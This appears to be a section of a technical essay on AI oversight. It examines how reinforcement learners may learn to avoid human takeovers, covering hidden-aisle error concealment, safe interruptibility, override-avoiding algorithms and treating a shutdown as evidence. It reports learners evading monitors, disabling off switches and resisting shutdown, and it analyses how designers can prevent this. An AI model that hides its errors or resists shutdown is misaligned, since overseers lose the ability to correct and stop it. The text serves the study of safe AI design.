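Still, the simulation shows why comparing training runs by number of takeovers can be misleading. The run with the lax supervisor would have had the fewest takeovers but one of the worst drivers.

### What a learner gains by avoiding takeovers

When takeovers cost reward, the learner can do better by making fewer errors or by making errors that nobody stops. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose a warehouse robot can use an aisle in full view of its supervisor or one behind a tall shelf, and gets −1 for each takeover:

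| Per 100 trips | Visible aisle | Hidden aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 | 40 |
| Share caught | 80% | 10% |
| Takeovers | 8 | 4 |
| Reward from takeovers alone | −8 | −4 |
| Reward if each error also costs 1 | −18 | −44 |

If the robot is trained on takeovers alone, it should learn to choose the hidden aisle, where it makes four times as many errors. Trips behind the shelf lead to fewer penalties, so the robot can learn this without any concept of hiding or of a supervisor. Training it on an independent record of errors, such as an inspection of the goods, makes the visible aisle the better choice.

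This argument for an avoidance incentive depends on several premises:

1. Takeovers lower the reward that the learner is trying to increase.
2. The learner can make takeovers less likely without behaving better.
3. It discovers how to do so, by trial and error or by planning.
4. Doing so brings more reward than behaving well.
5. The learning algorithm carries the effect of a takeover back to the choices that made it more or less likely.

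In most of the robot experiments, the second premise mostly doesn't hold. An arm with a few seconds to insert a peg in front of an attentive operator has little opportunity to avoid being seen. The moon lander that stayed in the air so that nobody would stop it is a clearer case, though it avoided takeovers by not doing its task. In the Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues, the learner could get past the automated Blocker that was supposed to stop it, because it found situations that the Blocker misjudged.

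A learner could also exploit the way supervisors adjust their standards. Wang and colleagues suggest that designers consider having a capable robot occasionally make deliberate, low-stakes mistakes, because people might then make fewer unnecessary corrections, which would reduce their workload. They have not tested this. If it works, a learner penalized for every takeover might learn to make such mistakes by itself, and its supervisors would also become less alert to real errors.

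#### Interruptions that cost reward without a penalty

The incentive can arise even when the designer doesn't penalize interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse, for a reward of 0.6, or carry boxes in from outside, for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, ignoring the time the robot takes to go outside. The robot learns to stay inside and sort, even though the designer considers the boxes outside more important.

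If the robot could disable its off switch, doing so would raise the value of carrying boxes from 0.5 back to 1. Orseau and Armstrong want to prevent both outcomes, as well as the opposite problem of a learner that seeks interruptions.

Discarding the interrupted episodes isn't a reliable solution because, as they point out, it can also bias learning. In the HABC example, leaving rescued episodes unlabeled made the policy look more successful than it was.

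### Learning as if no one will interrupt again

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the learner's own policy that replaces its actions with safe ones, such as stopping. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best with no further interruptions.

Whether a learner has this property depends on how it estimates the value of its next step. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, uses

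r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all the actions the learner could take next. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the robot really carries out, even if an interruption forced it.

In a simplified version of the warehouse, the robot either sorts boxes for a reward of 0.6, or goes outside for no immediate reward and carries a box on the next step for a reward of 1. Interruptions replace carrying with a shutdown half the time. With γ = 0.9, the estimated values of going outside are:

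| Algorithm | Next action used in the estimate | Value of going outside | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one available | 0.90 | Go outside |
| Sarsa | The one carried out | 0.45 | Sort boxes |
| Safe Sarsa | One drawn from the learner's own policy | About 0.90 | Go outside |

Safe Sarsa is Orseau and Armstrong's modified version. They prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not.

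#### What the proofs assume

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require a finite number of states, a way to get from any state to any other, and a learner that tries every action in every state infinitely often. They describe what happens in the limit, so they don't show how a robot behaves after an afternoon of training.

Constant interruptions could prevent the exploration the system needs. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let it ignore some instructions to interrupt, but less often over time. One of their schedules obeys an instruction at step t with probability 1 − c/log t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the system would still ignore about 7% of instructions after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this share, and the operator can try again on the next step, but it is awkward for an emergency stop to depend on letting the system ignore some instructions.

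The interruption must also work through the robot's actions. Suppose the robot proposes to carry a box and the system shuts it down instead. If the log records the proposal as the action taken, trying to carry a box will appear to lead to a shutdown sometimes, and a robot trained with Q-learning would learn to expect interruptions as part of how the world works. The log therefore has to attribute the result to the action the robot carried out. Physically picking up the robot is harder to handle, because the person moves it in a way that none of its own actions would.

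Finally, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has specified the task reward correctly, so the learner loses no information about the task by ignoring interruptions. The assumption doesn't hold for RLIF, whose only reward comes from takeovers. RLIF's algorithm is off-policy, like Q-learning, but this doesn't remove its incentive to avoid takeovers, because avoiding them is its task.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They see this as a counterexample to the worry that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown. The proof shows that such an agent can be designed to accept interruptions, but it doesn't show that agents trained by other methods will. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a policy with high reward can be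 made safe in the same way.

### Which algorithms avoid overrides

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to those methods and to more kinds of interference. In its model, P(a | π, s) is the probability that the robot carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. P can represent a person who takes control, a rule that blocks certain actions, or a damaged motor. Because P can depend on the whole policy, it can also represent an overseer who inspects the policy before letting it run.

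They distinguish two ways for a learner to avoid overrides. It can move toward states where overrides are less restrictive, for instance by hiding from its supervisor or disabling an off switch in advance. Or it can change its policy so that the override has less effect at the current step, for instance by choosing actions that don't trigger a block or by appearing harmless to an overseer who inspects it. Which of these a learner has reason to do depends on what its algorithm optimizes:

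| What the algorithm optimizes | Example | Incentive to avoid overrides |
|---|---|---|
| The total reward received, overrides included | Evolution strategies, which try out many policies and keep changes that raise the reward | Both kinds |
| Values that assume the best action at every later step | Q-learning | None |
| Values that assume the learner's own actions at every later step | Safe Sarsa | None |
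| Values based on the actions carried out | Sarsa | Moving to states with fewer overrides |

Q-learning's equations contain the rewards and the effects of each action, but not P, so their solution is the policy that would be best if nobody overrode anything. Langlois and Everitt also report experimental results that agree with the theory.

Langlois and Everitt show that whether an algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it learns about the policy it is following, doesn't predict how it responds to overrides. Sarsa, its safer variant and evolution strategies are all on-policy, but they respond in three different ways. Earlier researchers had suspected that the important difference was between on-policy and off-policy algorithms.

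#### When ignoring overrides helps

Ignoring overrides can also stop a learner from relying on being rescued. Suppose a car can save time by driving close to the edge of the road, and a supervisor always steers it back. An algorithm that optimizes the reward received will favor the edge, because the supervisor keeps the car from leaving the road. Once the supervisor is gone, the car will drive off the road. Q-learning would evaluate the edge as if nobody would help, which is what we want if the car will later drive alone.

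To do that, though, Q-learning needs data on what happens when the car keeps going. If the supervisor always prevents the crash, the data contain no crashes. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming that the learner tries everything, which a safety driver is there to prevent.

Sometimes a learner should take interference into account. Langlois and Everitt note that an algorithm that ignores overrides will also fail to detect and avoid damage to itself. If a robot's motor weakens each time it lifts a heavy box, the robot will keep planning as if the motor were undamaged. A designer may want the robot to adjust its plans for broken hardware but not for a person pressing stop, and using one algorithm for everything doesn't separate the two.

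### Treating a shutdown as evidence

A third design lets the learner use an interruption as information about what the person wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of human feedback, including switching a robot off, as choices that reveal a person's preferences. The person compares letting the robot carry out its plan with having it stop, and usually picks the better option. The probability of a shutdown is

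P(off) = e^(β R_stop) / (e^(β R_stop) + e^(β R_continue)),

where each R is the value of that outcome to the person, and β is higher the more reliably they choose the better one.

Suppose the warehouse robot is outside in the rain and considers two possibilities equally likely. Either the person cares only about the boxes, so continuing is worth 1, or the person also wants to keep the robot dry, so continuing is worth −1. Stopping is worth 0 in both cases. With β = 2, the person shuts the robot down with probability 12% in the first case and 88% in the second. After one shutdown, the robot should be 88% confident that the person wants to keep it dry.

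The three designs lead to different behavior if the robot can tell when it's raining and can disable its off switch at no cost:

| How the robot treats shutdowns | In the rain | Off switch |
|---|---|---|
| As lost reward | Goes outside if it can prevent the shutdown | Disables it |
| As something to ignore | Goes outside and gets shut down again | Leaves it alone |
| As evidence of the person's preferences | Stays inside | Has no reason to disable it |

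The second robot is right if the designer's reward already accounts for the risk of rain, while the third is right if the designer forgot about rain and the shutdown reveals the omission. When a robot learns from takeovers because nobody can write down the full reward, such omissions are much more common than rewards that already account for the risk.

Treating shutdowns as evidence doesn't always remove the incentive to resist them. If the robot had started out 99% sure that the person cared only about boxes, one shutdown would raise the other possibility from 1% to just 7%. It would still expect continuing to be worth 0.86, so it would have a reason to prevent the shutdown. The design therefore works better when the robot starts out unsure of what people want.

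It also requires a good model of why people press the switch. The formula assumes that the person knows what the robot is about to do and is reacting to it. Someone might instead shut the robot down to go to lunch, just as some Claude Code users interrupted the agent because they already had enough help. If people shut the robot down for unrelated reasons 20% of the time, whatever their preferences, one shutdown should make the robot 75% rather than 88% confident that it should stay dry.
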